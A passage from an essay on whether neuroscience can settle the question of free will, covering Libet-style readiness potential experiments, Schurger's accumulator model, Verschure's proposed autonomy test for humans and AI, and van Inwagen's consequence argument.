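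If the start of the readiness potential caused people to become aware of the urge to move, earlier readiness potentials should go with earlier urges. Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer tested this in 1999 by comparing movements for which people reported early and late urges. They found that the readiness potential instead began later when the urge came earlier. A second signal, the lateralised readiness potential, did begin earlier when the urge came earlier. This signal is the difference in activity between the two sides of the brain as it prepares to move one hand. But when Schlegel and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, they did not find a relationship between this second signal and the timing of the urge.

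The readiness potential also precedes movements that people don't notice making, though it is smaller. Keller and Heckhausen found this when they had eight people count down by threes from 3,521 and watched for small movements of the wrist or fingers. So a readiness potential doesn't by itself show that someone has decided to do anything.

### Predicting which choice someone will make

A readiness potential might show that a movement is coming, but Libet's students had only one movement to make. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues tried to predict which of two movements people would choose. They had people lie in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, and watch letters that changed every half second. People pressed a button with their left or right hand whenever they liked, then said which letter had been on the screen when they decided.

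Activity in two brain regions, one at the front and one in the parietal cortex further back, carried some information about which hand participants would use seven seconds later. Because the scanner's signal lags behind brain activity, the researchers estimated that this information was present about ten seconds before the movement. Participants said they had decided only about one second before moving.

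Ten seconds is much longer than Libet's gap, but the predictions were only slightly better than chance, which is 50% when there are two options. In a similar experiment by Soon's group in 2013, people chose whether to add or subtract numbers. According to Shepherd, the best predictions came up to four seconds before the reported decision and were right 59.5% of the time.

Results like these could mean that the brain had already decided and the scanner could barely detect the decision, or that people started with a slight leaning and decided later. If you know that a friend rarely picks the same hand three times in a row, you can predict her next choice better than chance even if she hasn't made up her mind. Better scanners might help separate the two explanations, but accurate predictions alone would not show that the brain had already decided, since a strong leaning can also make a choice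 easy to predict.

Itzhak Fried and colleagues predicted decisions more accurately, but less far in advance. They recorded 1,019 neurons in 12 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. As Lavazza reports, 256 neurons in one motor area were enough to predict an approaching decision to move with more than 80% accuracy, 700 ms before people said they had decided. This shows that the build-up before a movement appears in recordings from inside the brain as well as from the scalp. But something other than an early decision could still explain the build-up.

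### How a ramp can appear without a decision

The best-known explanation of this kind comes from Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*. Libet's task gives people no reason to move at one moment rather than another. Without such a reason, the researchers proposed, people bring their motor system close to the point at which it would start a movement, and random fluctuations then push it past that point.

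In their model, a single number x stands for the level of activity. It changes according to the equation

dx = (I − kx)dt + c·dW

and the movement starts when x first reaches a threshold, β. The symbols have the following meanings:

- dx is the change in activity during a very short time, dt.
- I is a constant push towards moving. Schurger and colleagues call it urgency, because people know that they are supposed to move sooner or later.
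- k is the leak. The higher the activity already is, the faster it drains away.
- dW is a random step, equally likely to be up or down.
- c sets the size of the random steps.

Without random steps, activity would rise until the leak cancelled the push, at x = I/k. Schurger and colleagues used I = 0.11 and k = 0.5, so activity would settle at 0.22, below the threshold of 0.298, and the person would never move. With random steps (c = 0.1), activity fluctuates around 0.22 by about 0.1 and eventually crosses the threshold.

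The leak is slow, so these fluctuations fade gradually. If activity is high now, it was probably fairly high a second ago. This is called autocorrelation, and it is why averaging produces a ramp.

Imagine that we run the model for a long time and pick out the moments when activity is at the threshold. We then look back from each of these moments and average what we find. For a process of this kind, the average activity a time t earlier is

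I/k + (β − I/k)e^(−kt)

With the numbers above, and time in seconds, the average rises in a smooth curve from about 0.249 two seconds before the crossing to 0.267 one second before and 0.298 at the threshold. The curve in the simulations arises in the same way, but it is steeper near the end because Schurger's team counted only the first crossing in each trial. They then turned the curve upside down because the readiness potential is a change towards negative voltage.

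Two seconds before the crossing, activity was on average a little above its usual level, but this was nothing special. On many other occasions it was just as high and then fell back. The average leaves out those occasions because no movement followed them. An average of share prices over the weeks before each one first reached £100 would also show a climb, even if the prices moved at random. That climb would not show that investors had decided weeks earlier to take the prices to £100.

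Libet's method selects recordings in the same way, since it includes only those that end in a movement. So the start of the readiness potential need not be the time of a decision. Schurger and colleagues suggest using "decision" for when activity crosses the threshold, which they place about 150 ms before the button press. On average, their participants reported that the urge to move came 152 ms before the press. If both figures are right, there is no long gap between the decision and awareness of it. But doubts about what such reports measure make the match less convincing.

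The model's random steps do not show that anything in the brain is undetermined. A coin toss is random for most purposes even if physics fixes how the coin lands, and the same could be true of fluctuations in the brain.

### Testing the model

Schurger's team repeated Libet's task with 16 people. They chose the model's push, leak and threshold to match how long people waited before moving, then used the same values to predict the shape of the readiness potential. The prediction accounted for 96% of the variation in the average readiness potential of the 14 people who had a usable signal. This is a stronger test than choosing the values to fit the readiness potential itself, but a model can fit a curve without describing what produced it.

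They also tested a new prediction. If activity is always fluctuating, people should respond faster to a surprise when their activity happens to be close to the threshold. In a second task, people again moved whenever they liked, but sometimes they heard a click and had to press the button at once. In the half second before the click, the scalp signal was more negative for the fastest third of these responses than for the slowest third.

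People could not have been preparing for a click they could not predict. They might have been about to move anyway when it came, so the researchers asked them to say "coincidence" when this happened and excluded those trials, about 4% of the total. Fast responses were also no more common late in a trial, so a steadily growing readiness to move did not explain the result. The result is the paper's best evidence that slow fluctuations matter even when nobody is about to move. Still, Schurger and colleagues say their study shows only that the readiness potential could reflect such fluctuations, not that it does.

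In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, Schurger (2018) later explored a version of the model in which the random steps are correlated over time. He did this because the steps in the original model are independent of one another, unlike noise in real brains.

A more serious difficulty comes from an experiment that Schurger helped to run, reported in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018). People waited for a target to appear on a screen. In some blocks they could skip the wait whenever they chose, and in others they skipped when instructed. The scalp signal varied less and less from trial to trial as a skip approached, and this happened more when people chose the time themselves. The accumulator model could reproduce this pattern only with the extra assumption that noise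 in the brain decreases before people act. A process that reduces noise just before an action looks rather like preparation. So fluctuations may explain much, but not all, of the readiness potential.

### Do choices that matter begin in the same way?

Libet's students were only picking, since nothing depended on when they flexed their wrists. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) tested whether having something at stake makes a difference in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, the charity experiment that Buccella and colleagues cite. They analysed recordings from 18 people who saw the names of two charities at a time. In some blocks, participants chose which charity would receive the $1,000. In others, each charity would receive $500 whichever button they pressed.

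People treated the two tasks differently. They took 2.3 seconds on average over the choices that mattered and about one second over the arbitrary ones. Their choices matched their earlier ratings 91% of the time when the choice mattered and 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, when it was arbitrary.

Only the arbitrary choices had a statistically significant readiness potential. Because failing to find a signal doesn't show that there is none, Maoz and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the presence and the absence of an effect. Their first analysis was inconclusive. With a different baseline period, the data were about three times as probable if there was no readiness potential as if there was one. Individual results also varied, with 5 of the 18 participants showing a significant slope before consequential choices and 14 before arbitrary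 ones.

Slower choices might have blurred the signal, so the researchers compared each person's faster consequential choices with their slower arbitrary ones, and the difference remained. The lateralised readiness potential, however, was the same for both kinds of choice. This makes sense if the final command to move the hand is similar in each case but the process that leads up to it is not. Maoz and colleagues extended Schurger's model along these lines, so that noise settles arbitrary choices and a separate process that compares the value of the options settles consequential ones.

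The experiment did not show that consciousness plays a larger part in consequential choices. The researchers did not ask people when they became aware of deciding, partly because they distrusted Libet's clock. They also think other brain activity, which they did not measure, probably precedes such choices.

A later experiment did not find the same difference. At the 2023 meeting of the Neurophilosophy of Free Will Consortium, Guillaume Pech presented results from 50 people who chose between two options to fill gauges. Full gauges raised their payment from €15 to as much as €22 in some conditions and added nothing in another. Pech's team found evidence that the readiness potential was the same in all conditions. But people, who indicated their choices by squeezing a handgrip, squeezed harder when money was at stake and felt that those choices were more voluntary.

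Pech's experiment had more participants, but its results may not conflict with the charity experiment's, because working out which option fills a gauge faster may be too different from choosing between two good causes. The charity experiment may also have missed a weak signal. Until someone runs both tasks on the same people, it seems reasonable to believe that the readiness potential can be weak or absent before some consequential choices, but not to conclude that it is weak or absent before all of them.

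### What researchers still dispute, and what they have not tested

Few researchers doubt that a readiness potential usually comes before arbitrary movements, or that it begins before people report an urge to move. *Circular causality in volition* (Liljenström, 2025) describes a broader consensus that the potential precedes voluntary actions in general, but the charity experiment gives some reason to doubt the broader claim.

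Researchers still disagree about what the signal means. *Probing for intentions*, an experimental study, found that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect people's awareness that they are preparing to move. The early part could still reflect either unconscious preparation or only fluctuations. At the consortium's meeting, Schurger debated this with John-Dylan Haynes, one of Soon's co-authors, and the two planned to design a test that could show whether decisions happen early or late. Another team proposed using magnetic pulses to suppress activity in motor areas for about half an hour. If the extended model is right, this should weaken the early readiness potential and change how quickly people make arbitrary choices, but not how quickly they make consequential ones.

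Researchers also disagree about which decision Libet's experiment timed. *The performance of mind* argues that his students had consciously decided to move before any readiness potential began, since they had agreed to do the task, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the earlier conscious decision caused the movement, because nobody recorded their brain activity when they agreed to take part.

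Vinding and colleagues had 22 people form an intention to press a key and then wait about two and a half seconds before pressing it. A slow brain signal appeared about 380 ms before people said they had formed the intention, and it was separate from the readiness potential just before the press. So brain activity may also precede simple plans, although this result, like Libet's, depends on people's own reports of timing.

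Most decisions people care about take much longer. None of these experiments recorded the brain of someone spending a month deciding whether to leave her job, keeping a promise that had become inconvenient, struggling not to have another drink, or deciding to commit a crime. The charity experiment came closest to a moral choice, but both options were good causes, so neither choice was wrong.

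## Can an experiment show whether we have free will?

In 1983 Libet's team wrote that their results seemed to limit how far people consciously start and control their actions. Libet did not claim to have shown that people lack free will, and the team left room for the veto and for acts that people consciously deliberate about beforehand. Racine (2017), in *A Proposal for a Scientifically-Informed and Instrumentalist Account of Free Will*, notes that few later writers kept to this middle position. The psychologist Daniel Wegner, for example, argued that conscious will is an illusion.

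According to the interpretation claim, it is philosophers' job to get from Libet's recordings to a conclusion about free will. People usually imagine that this job starts when the experiment is over.

### From Libet's data to "no free will"

A fairly complete version of the argument has eight steps:

1. The readiness potential begins before people report an urge to move. (Empirical)
2. By the time the readiness potential begins, the brain has decided to move. (Empirical, once we have said what counts as a decision)
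3. People consciously decide to move at the time when they report the urge. (Empirical, once we have said whether an urge is a decision)
4. So a conscious decision does not start the movement. (Follows from 1, 2 and 3)
5. An act is free only if a conscious decision starts it. (Conceptual)
6. So the students' movements were not free. (Follows from 4 and 5)
7. All other voluntary acts begin in the same way. (Empirical)
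8. So nobody ever acts freely. (Follows from 4, 5 and 7)

Brain recordings could not establish the premise that an act is free only if a conscious decision starts it. If a future laboratory recorded every neuron in a student's brain, researchers could tell which neurons fired first and which led to the movement, but not whether freedom requires a conscious start.

Many philosophers think experiments do not show that we lack free will. *Philosophical Puzzles Evade Empirical Evidence* (Sarıhan, 2017) describes their reply to Wegner, that an action can be free because it fits the person's beliefs and desires and nobody forced her to do it. By that standard, a student who flexes her wrist because she has agreed to take part in an experiment acts freely, regardless of when she becomes aware of the urge to move.

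The premise also has odd consequences outside the laboratory. Balaguer (2019), in *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*, points out that a driver puts on her seatbelt, turns the key and looks in the mirror without consciously deciding to do each one. If only acts that begin with a conscious decision are free, most of what she does on an ordinary drive is unfree, and we could know that without Libet's experiments.

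A defender of the argument could use a weaker premise instead, that an act is free only if a conscious decision helps to cause it. But Libet's data do not show that conscious decisions cause nothing. As Balaguer says, the process that leads to a movement could begin before the conscious decision and still run through it. The movement could then depend on the decision even though the decision didn't start the process, just as the last domino in a row falls only if the middle ones do.

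### Mele on urges, intentions and decisions

The philosopher Alfred Mele, whose books on these experiments include *Effective Intentions* (2009) and *Free* (2014), mainly disputes the claim that the brain has already decided when the readiness potential begins. Libet used "urge", "wanting", "intention" and "decision" almost interchangeably, but Mele thinks they are different things. Someone on a diet can feel an urge to eat a second slice of cake without intending to. To decide, in Mele's sense, is to form an intention and so settle what to do. The early part of the readiness potential might therefore reflect an urge, or something that leads to one, and the decision might come later.

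Mele's first piece of evidence comes from another of Libet's experiments, in which students prepared to flex at a set time but knew they were supposed to stop themselves just before it. Their brain activity built up much as it does before a real movement. Mele argues that they can't have intended to flex at that time, since they knew they wouldn't, and that this kind of build-up can therefore occur without an intention to move.

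His other evidence comes from reaction times. In an experiment by Haggard and Elena Magno, people responded to a sound, and their muscles became active an average of 231 milliseconds after it. If, on hearing the sound, people form an intention to respond immediately, that intention takes less than 231 milliseconds to produce muscle activity. If intentions in Libet's task work at the same speed, they arise close to the time when people reported the urge, and well after the readiness potential begins.

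Mele's argument about reaction times seems weaker. People who have already agreed to respond to a sound may not need to form a new intention when they hear it, and the brain may start a movement more quickly in response to a signal than without one. Still, Mele doesn't have to prove that the decision comes late, because the argument against free will depends on it coming early and the recordings don't show that it does.

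Mele also doubts that all voluntary acts begin the way wrist movements do. He cites an experiment with women who wanted to examine their breasts for lumps during the next month. Researchers asked some of them to choose a time and place and write it down. All the women in this group did the examination, compared with 53% of the others. Their conscious plans seem to have made a difference weeks later. Anyone who argues that unconscious brain activity produced both the plan and the examination needs evidence about plans of this kind, which Libet's experiment doesn't provide.

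Mele's objections are the kind of interpretation that philosophy is supposedly left with, but several of them concern choices Libet made before he recorded anything, such as what to ask the students to report and what to call it. An experimenter who wants to time decisions needs a view about how they differ from urges before she can write the instructions. If she leaves the interpretation until afterwards, she may have timed the wrong thing.

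### Balaguer on what the timing leaves open

Mele shows that the data are consistent with conscious decisions. That is not enough for libertarians about free will, who hold that some free decisions must also be undetermined. If researchers can predict a decision from brain activity seconds earlier, that seems to count against the libertarian view.

Balaguer asks whether experiments have ruled out one libertarian kind of freedom. He does not argue about which kind deserves the name "free will", which he regards as a question about words. His definition of the libertarian kind concerns what he calls torn decisions, in which someone has reasons for more than one option, has no view about which is best, and decides while still feeling torn. For example, a woman might have until the end of the day to decide whether to accept her dream job in a city she hates.

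On Balaguer's definition, people are free if at least some of their torn decisions meet two conditions. Until the moment of choice, each of the best options must have roughly the same probability of being chosen, given the complete state of the universe and all the laws of nature. The decision must also play a proper part in causing what the person does. Balaguer assumes that decisions are brain events, so he thinks whether any of them meet these conditions is an empirical question.

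His reply to Libet is that free will requires very little to be undetermined. Suppose Ralph is in an ice cream parlour and feels torn between chocolate and vanilla. Earlier events could guarantee that he will choose one of the two at eight o'clock without settling which. A readiness potential might help cause the decision but have no influence on the flavour he chooses.

This works well for Ralph but less well for Libet's students, who had only one movement to make and had to decide when to make it. A build-up of activity before the movement could easily affect that decision. Balaguer could give a better reply. He does not count picking, such as taking one of ten identical cans of soup, as a torn decision, because nobody feels torn. Libet's students were only picking, so the experiment may not have included any torn decisions.

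The fMRI experiments by Soon, Haynes and their colleagues look more threatening because they predicted which button people would press. But the predictions were right at best about 60% of the time, and Balaguer suggests that even this accuracy may have come from some people unconsciously planning their choice beforehand, just as you might think of a number as soon as someone tells you not to pick one yet. The predictive activity was in brain areas that researchers associate with forming and storing plans.

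Balaguer supposes that about 20% of people did this. If the scanner detected all of their plans and was no better than guessing for everyone else, the accuracy would be

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%

which is about what the researchers found. This doesn't show that his explanation is true. Every participant might instead have had a slight leaning. But it shows that the same figure could come from a group in which most decisions were still open. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* likewise warns that anything less than close to perfect accuracy may be equivocal. It adds that some digital filters can leak information from later in a recording into earlier parts of it, which would make a prediction look better than it was.

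Balaguer's claim is hard to refute because it is only about some torn decisions. He accepts that moods, magnetic pulses and unconscious motives influence many of our choices. But he says it would be rational to conclude that people lack this kind of freedom if researchers could find torn decisions in the brain, examined a large random sample, and found that earlier unconscious events had influenced the outcome every time. Nobody can do this yet. Nor has anyone shown that some torn decisions are undetermined, which Balaguer calls an "extremely controversial empirical hypothesis". So the experiments have given no reason to reject libertarian freedom or to believe in it.

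If researchers someday found that some torn decisions are undetermined, many sceptics would say that Ralph's choice of chocolate was a matter of luck, like a coin toss. Balaguer replies that the undetermined event is Ralph's own conscious choice, not something that happens to him before he chooses, so Ralph settles the matter. Whether this gives him enough control to be free is a conceptual question that further measurement could not answer. An experiment that seemed to prove free will would therefore need a conceptual premise, as would one that seemed to disprove it.

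### Three views about what evidence can do

Sarıhan thinks that data can't settle philosophical questions at all. One of his examples is the old question of whether we see the world directly, which some scientists think hallucinations have answered. They argue that since a hallucination can feel the same as seeing a real object, we must always be aware of an image that the brain has made. Sarıhan replies that people have known about hallucinations for centuries, so if the argument worked, it would have worked without neuroscience. The argument also assumes that someone who hallucinates a lemon sees something. A philosopher can say that the person only seems to see something, and a brain scan can't settle which view is right.

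He is right that a finding doesn't settle such a question by itself. But he defends the general claim that evidence can't settle philosophical questions by saying that any question it could settle would not be philosophical. This is Russell's rule again, and it makes the claim true by definition. Evidence can bear on at least Balaguer's kind of freedom, since a large enough study of torn decisions could show that we lack it.

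Jerry Coyne and the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky hold nearly the opposite view, that the evidence has already answered the question. Coyne's test would return someone to the moment of a decision, with every molecule where it was, to see whether she could choose differently. Nobody can run this test, so Coyne relies on the general evidence that brains obey the laws of physics. He allows that quantum chance might change the outcome, but says that this wouldn't be free will. That last point is the claim about luck that Balaguer disputes, not a finding of physics.

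Sapolsky does not rely on Libet either. In *Determined* (2023) he says the important question is where an intention came from, not exactly when it formed. He traces an action back through the activity of neurons a second earlier, hormones earlier that day, then adolescence, childhood, the womb, genes and culture. He challenges anyone who believes in free will to show him a neuron whose activity did not depend on this history. BBC Science Focus' *How the experiment that nearly killed free will is still haunting neuroscience* explains that, on Sapolsky's view, deciding to move to London next year comes from the same deterministic circuitry as deciding to move your hand away from a hot stove.

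Sapolsky's evidence that biology and upbringing shape what people do is strong, and it counts against the view that an uncaused self steers the body. But his challenge also relies on a conceptual assumption that a free act would have to come from neurons unaffected by their past. Most philosophers who believe in free will don't accept this. They could point out that someone planning to move to London for a job will usually drop the plan if the job falls through, whereas people pull their hands off hot stoves without considering any reasons. That difference would remain even if both behaviors used the same circuits and everything in those circuits had a cause.

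The philosopher Adam Piovarchy made a related criticism in a 2023 article on the book in *The Conversation*. He said that Sapolsky treats the question as purely scientific, when we first need some idea of what free will is and how it relates to moral responsibility. Sapolsky's conclusion could still be right, and some philosophers have defended premises similar to his. But he would have to defend his premise by argument, because more evidence about hormones and genes would only strengthen a part of his case that most of his critics already accept.

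The philosopher Mario De Caro thinks that philosophy and science need each other here, because several theories of free will depend on empirical claims. Libertarianism is the clearest case, because it holds that some decisions are undetermined, and analyzing the word "free" can't show whether that is true.

Experiments could also challenge compatibilists, many of whom say that people act freely when they respond to reasons. Psychologists have found that people sometimes invent reasons for what they have done without realising it, and that apparently unimportant things like mood affect what they do. These findings don't threaten Balaguer's claim, which is only about some torn decisions. Someone who thinks that acting freely means acting for reasons should be more worried, and would want to know how often people are wrong about why they acted.

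De Caro's view fits these examples best. It counts against the separation claim, since philosophers who accept it need scientists' results. It also complicates the interpretation claim, because experimenters can use a theory of free will to work out which measurements would matter. Balaguer's theory, for instance, gives them a reason to study people who feel torn and to look for what settles their choice.

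### Can anyone measure free will?

Some researchers have tried to avoid the dispute by operationalising free will, or defining it by a procedure that measures it. Lavazza proposes treating free will as a capacity that people have to different degrees. Psychologists would test skills needed to control behaviour, such as stopping a habitual response or switching between tasks, and combine the results into an index. Neuroscientists could then look for the brain activity that goes with high and low scores.

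An index like this could be useful for showing, for instance, that someone with frontal lobe damage has less control over her actions than most people. But it couldn't show how much control is enough for free will. A sceptic who thinks that nobody has enough could accept every score, just as two people can agree on everyone's height but disagree about who counts as tall.

Racine suggests we stop asking whether free will exists and treat the concept as a tool that researchers can improve as they learn how it works in people's lives. He defines free will as a basic ability to imagine options and choose between them, and thinks this ability changes with circumstances and affects behaviour. He cites a study by Vohs and Schooler in which people cheated more after reading a text that encouraged belief in determinism. In another study, by Rigoni and colleagues, people who had read a text against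 free will had smaller readiness potentials.

In 2023 Oliver Genschow and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments. The texts changed what people believed about free will, but the researchers found little evidence that this changed how people acted.

Even if the effects were real, most of them would be effects on belief in free will. Racine reports, for example, that an urge to urinate decreases free will, but the researchers measured how strongly people believed in it. Someone with a full bladder may well feel less free, but it doesn't follow that she has lost any ability to choose. Racine could reply that he is studying free will as people experience it. That is reasonable to study, but it doesn't answer Sapolsky's question, since Sapolsky doesn't deny that people feel free. Racine's table of positions also counts every incompatibilist as denying free will, so it leaves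 out the libertarian view that Balaguer defends.

### Verschure's test

The most detailed proposal comes from Paul Verschure, a psychobiologist at the Miguel Hernández University of Elche, who published two papers on it in November 2026. In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (Verschure, 2026), he argues that free will is a form of control that animals evolved to live among others whose intentions they can't see, and that it is neither uncaused nor an illusion. He divides it into six capacities. Ruvid's *Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a press release from a network of Valencian universities, explains them with the example of a woman who finds a lost wallet while running to work.

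| Capacity | What it lets her do |
|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Imagine the owner discovering the loss |
| Endogenous drive | Consider her own needs, such as getting to work on time |
| Leeway | Think of several options, such as looking for the owner or going to the police |
| Normative self-governance | Work out what others expect and hold back from keeping the money |
| Diachronic integrity | Act in line with the values she has held for years |
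| Experiential ownership | Recognise the decision as her own |

Verschure gives each capacity a measure in *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (2026). In his model, an agent generates several possible courses of action, develops them using what it has learned, and selects one. It acts only if that course is coherent, similar predictions have been reliable in the past, and the reasons on one side clearly outweigh the conflict. Otherwise it goes back to generating options. An act is free to the degree that it comes from this process in the agent's own mind, with all six capacities working within certain limits.

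Verschure's test, the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy, involves disturbing one part of the process at a time and checking whether the predicted internal change comes before the change in behaviour. The test is meant to catch systems that only imitate a free agent. He says that no system has yet gone through the full test and that nobody has built the architecture to his specification. The press release's headline, that a new method makes it possible to measure the free will of artificial intelligence, is therefore premature.

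Verschure's account of Libet's experiment shows how much the answer depends on the definition of free will. He thinks that the readiness potential reflects preparation for the movement and that awareness of the urge does not start it. Wegner could agree with this, but he concludes that conscious will is an illusion, whereas Verschure concludes that free will is real and that the delay before awareness is a normal feature of it. They disagree about whether freedom requires a conscious decision to trigger the movement, and Verschure says it does not.

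### Where the measure takes a side

The measure of leeway is the best place to see what Verschure has assumed, because leeway is his version of the ability to do otherwise. His formula is

ℒ = B₀ × Λ(Δ₀)

- ℒ is the amount of leeway.
- B₀ is how evenly the agent's initial activity is spread over the possible courses of action. It is 0 if there is only one option and 1 if all the options are equally active.
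- Δ₀ describes how ordered or disordered the agent's internal activity is.
- Λ(Δ₀) is how far the agent can develop its options. It is highest when the activity is neither too rigid nor too chaotic.

B₀ is an entropy, a standard measure of spread, divided by its largest possible value. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of activity that go to N options, then

B₀ = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … ) / log N

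Suppose the woman with the wallet considers three options. If each has a third of the activity, B₀ is 1. If one has 80% and the other two have 10% each, B₀ is about 0.58.

The formula does not depend on whether more than one future was possible. Imagine two women who each find a wallet, and whose brains spread their activity over the same three options in the same way. One lives in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature already guarantee that she will go to the police. The other lives in a world where they leave open whether she will. The formula gives both women the same score. A libertarian would say that only the second woman could have done otherwise, and that the first considered several options but could take only one.

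Verschure describes a free act as "one of several acts the agent could have taken". In his test, this means that the agent generated several options and was able to select among them. Compatibilists and incompatibilists have argued since Hobbes about whether "could have" means this. Verschure says that compatibilism no longer has a role because his account removes the conflict it was supposed to resolve. But someone can score high on his test in a deterministic world, so anyone who accepts the test as a measure of free will has accepted compatibilism.

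He says he is replacing a vague concept with an exact one, and that "the uncaused component is dropped, and that is the point". He also considers the objection that if determinism is true, everything we do follows from the laws of nature and the remote past, neither of which is up to us. He says he has reframed this argument rather than defeated it, since an agent's own history of learning makes the difference to its choice. An incompatibilist will answer that in a deterministic world this history also follows from the remote past.

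Verschure replies to a different complaint, that his test only measures how closely a system resembles his own model. He says he took the six capacities from centuries of philosophical writing about free will, and that a system with a quite different design could pass. This is a fair answer to that complaint but not to the libertarian's, because philosophers have also written for centuries about whether the future is open, and he left that out.

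Experiments could still show that much of Verschure's theory is wrong. He predicts that an AI system whose rules come from outside will follow norms well in simple situations but fail on drive, leeway and ownership. If such a system fails on none of the six capacities, or on all of them, he says his theory of the architecture is wrong but the test still holds. Either result would count against his account of how agents control themselves, but not against his decision to call that control freedom.

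The same difficulty arises with people whose values come from someone else. Verschure accepts that a thoroughly indoctrinated person could pass his test, since she might govern herself by norms she sincerely holds as her own. Philosophers have long used imaginary cases of manipulation to argue that such a person is not free. Verschure points out that these cases are no longer imaginary for AI systems, because engineers use training every day to shape what these systems respond to. He wants to develop a further test that would trace where an agent's norms came from and check whether the agent can revise them. Such a test might show that someone else had installed a norm. But before researchers could score that result, they would have to decide whether an agent who acts on the norm is any less free than a person who got hers from her parents.

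## Who settles what "free will" means?

Before researchers can test whether an indoctrinated person is free, they need some view of what free will is. They can't answer this "what is" question by measuring something. It isn't plainly a question of value either, since someone can say that free will is the ability to do what one wants without having any view about what is worth wanting. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, lists "What is free will?" with "What is knowledge?" and "What is art?" as questions in the tradition of Socrates. He thinks disputes over such questions are especially likely to be about words.

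Incompatibilists believe they can prove that free will cannot exist in a deterministic world, even if they haven't settled every detail of what free will is.

### The consequence argument

The best-known argument that free will is incompatible with determinism is the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen set out in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). If determinism is true, everything we do follows from the remote past together with the laws of nature. Nobody has a choice about either, so nobody would have a choice about anything they do.

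Van Inwagen also gave a formal version, which makes it easier to see where the argument might fail. He writes Np to mean that p is true and nobody has ever had a choice about whether it is. The symbol □p means that p is necessarily true, like "all triangles have three sides", and p → q means "if p, then q". The argument uses two rules:

- Alpha: from □p, deduce Np.
- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), deduce Nq.

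According to Alpha, nobody has a choice about necessary truths. According to Beta, if nobody has a choice about something, nobody has a choice about its consequences either. For example, suppose nobody has a choice about whether an asteroid hits the moon tonight, or about whether the moon will have a new crater if one does. Then it seems nobody has a choice about whether the moon will have a new crater.

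Let P be the statement that Ted goes to the fridge for a beer. Let P₀ describe the whole world at some moment before there were any people, and let L be all the laws of nature.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. □((P₀ & L) → P) | This follows from determinism |
| 2. □(P₀ → (L → P)) | From 1, by logic |
| 3. N(P₀ → (L → P)) | From 2, by Alpha |
| 4. NP₀ | Premise: nobody has a choice about the remote past |
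| 5. N(L → P) | From 3 and 4, by Beta |
| 6. NL | Premise: nobody has a choice about the laws |
| 7. NP | From 5 and 6, by Beta |

So nobody, including Ted, has ever had a choice about whether Ted goes to the fridge. P could be any true statement, so the same argument applies to everything anyone does. If free will requires a choice about at least some of what we do, it is incompatible with determinism.

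Neither of the argument's two premises comes from experiments, though most people would agree that we have no control over the state of the world before people existed.

### A coin that nobody tossed

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample. Sally has a fair coin that she could toss but doesn't. The coin therefore does not land heads, and Sally has no choice about that, because she could not have made it land heads. Likewise, she has no choice about its not landing tails. But she does have a choice about whether it lands neither heads nor tails, since she could have tossed it.

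This is a problem because Alpha and Beta together imply that if Np and Nq are true, so is N(p & q). The formula p → (q → (p & q)) is a logical truth, so by Alpha nobody has a choice about it. Applying Beta with Np gives N(q → (p & q)), and applying it again with Nq gives N(p & q). In Sally's case Np and Nq are true but N(p & q) is false, so one of the rules must be wrong. Alpha is hard to doubt, so Beta is more likely to be wrong.

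But *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* points out that whether the argument is valid depends on what it means to have a choice. If it means being able to ensure an outcome, Sally had no choice about whether the coin landed heads. If it only means that she could have done something after which the coin might have landed heads, she did have a choice, and the case is no longer a counterexample. *How to Make Beta Better* reports that van Inwagen revised his interpretation of N because of McKay and Johnson's case.

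*Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) defends Beta in another way. On Robert Stalnaker's theory of what would have happened, either the coin would have landed heads if Sally had tossed it, or it would not have. Suppose it would have. Then Sally could have tossed the coin, and if she had, it would have landed heads. In one sense, she therefore had a choice about whether it landed heads, even though she had no way of knowing it.

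Other philosophers replaced Beta. David Widerker, and later Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield, proposed a rule that lets us deduce Nq only from Np and □(p → q), so p has to guarantee q. The argument then needs just three lines, which Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer, in *Do People Understand Determinism?*, give in roughly this form:

1. N(P₀ & L)
2. □((P₀ & L) → P)
3. So NP

Sally's coin does not refute the new rule. If p guarantees q, anyone who can make q false can also make p false, so it is hard to see how anyone could have a choice about q but not about p. But *Choices, conditionals, and necessity* (2020) reports that this rule also faces counterexamples like McKay and Johnson's. The shorter argument also has to assume that nobody has a choice about the past and the laws taken together. An incompatibilist cannot infer this from the separate premises about the past and the laws, because the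 coin example shows that this kind of inference can fail. Still, most people would probably find the combined premise plausible too.

The philosophers in this dispute made progress by imagining cases, proving what follows from the rules, and distinguishing meanings of "choice". If the argument is sound, they have learned without an experiment something about what could exist.

### What could Ted have done?

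David Lewis, a compatibilist, thought that the argument fails whatever the fate of Beta, because it relies on an ambiguity about what people are able to do. If Ted had stayed on the sofa in a deterministic world, either the past or the laws would have been different. Does this mean that Ted can change the laws of nature? Murray and colleagues set out three things that Lewis thought it might mean:

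- Ted could have done something such that, if he had done it, the laws would have been different.
- Ted could have done something that would have caused a violation of the laws.
- Ted could have done something that, with the past held fixed, would have violated the laws.

A compatibilist can accept the first claim, which says only that Ted could have stayed on the sofa and that the laws would then have been slightly different. She can deny the second, since staying on the sofa would not have caused anything miraculous. Lewis thought the consequence argument was unsound if "ability" had either of these meanings. The argument works if "ability" has the third meaning, but Lewis argued that this presupposes incompatibilism. Van Inwagen defended the third meaning with a thought experiment. He also objected that Lewis's view still requires ordinary people to be able to perform miracles.

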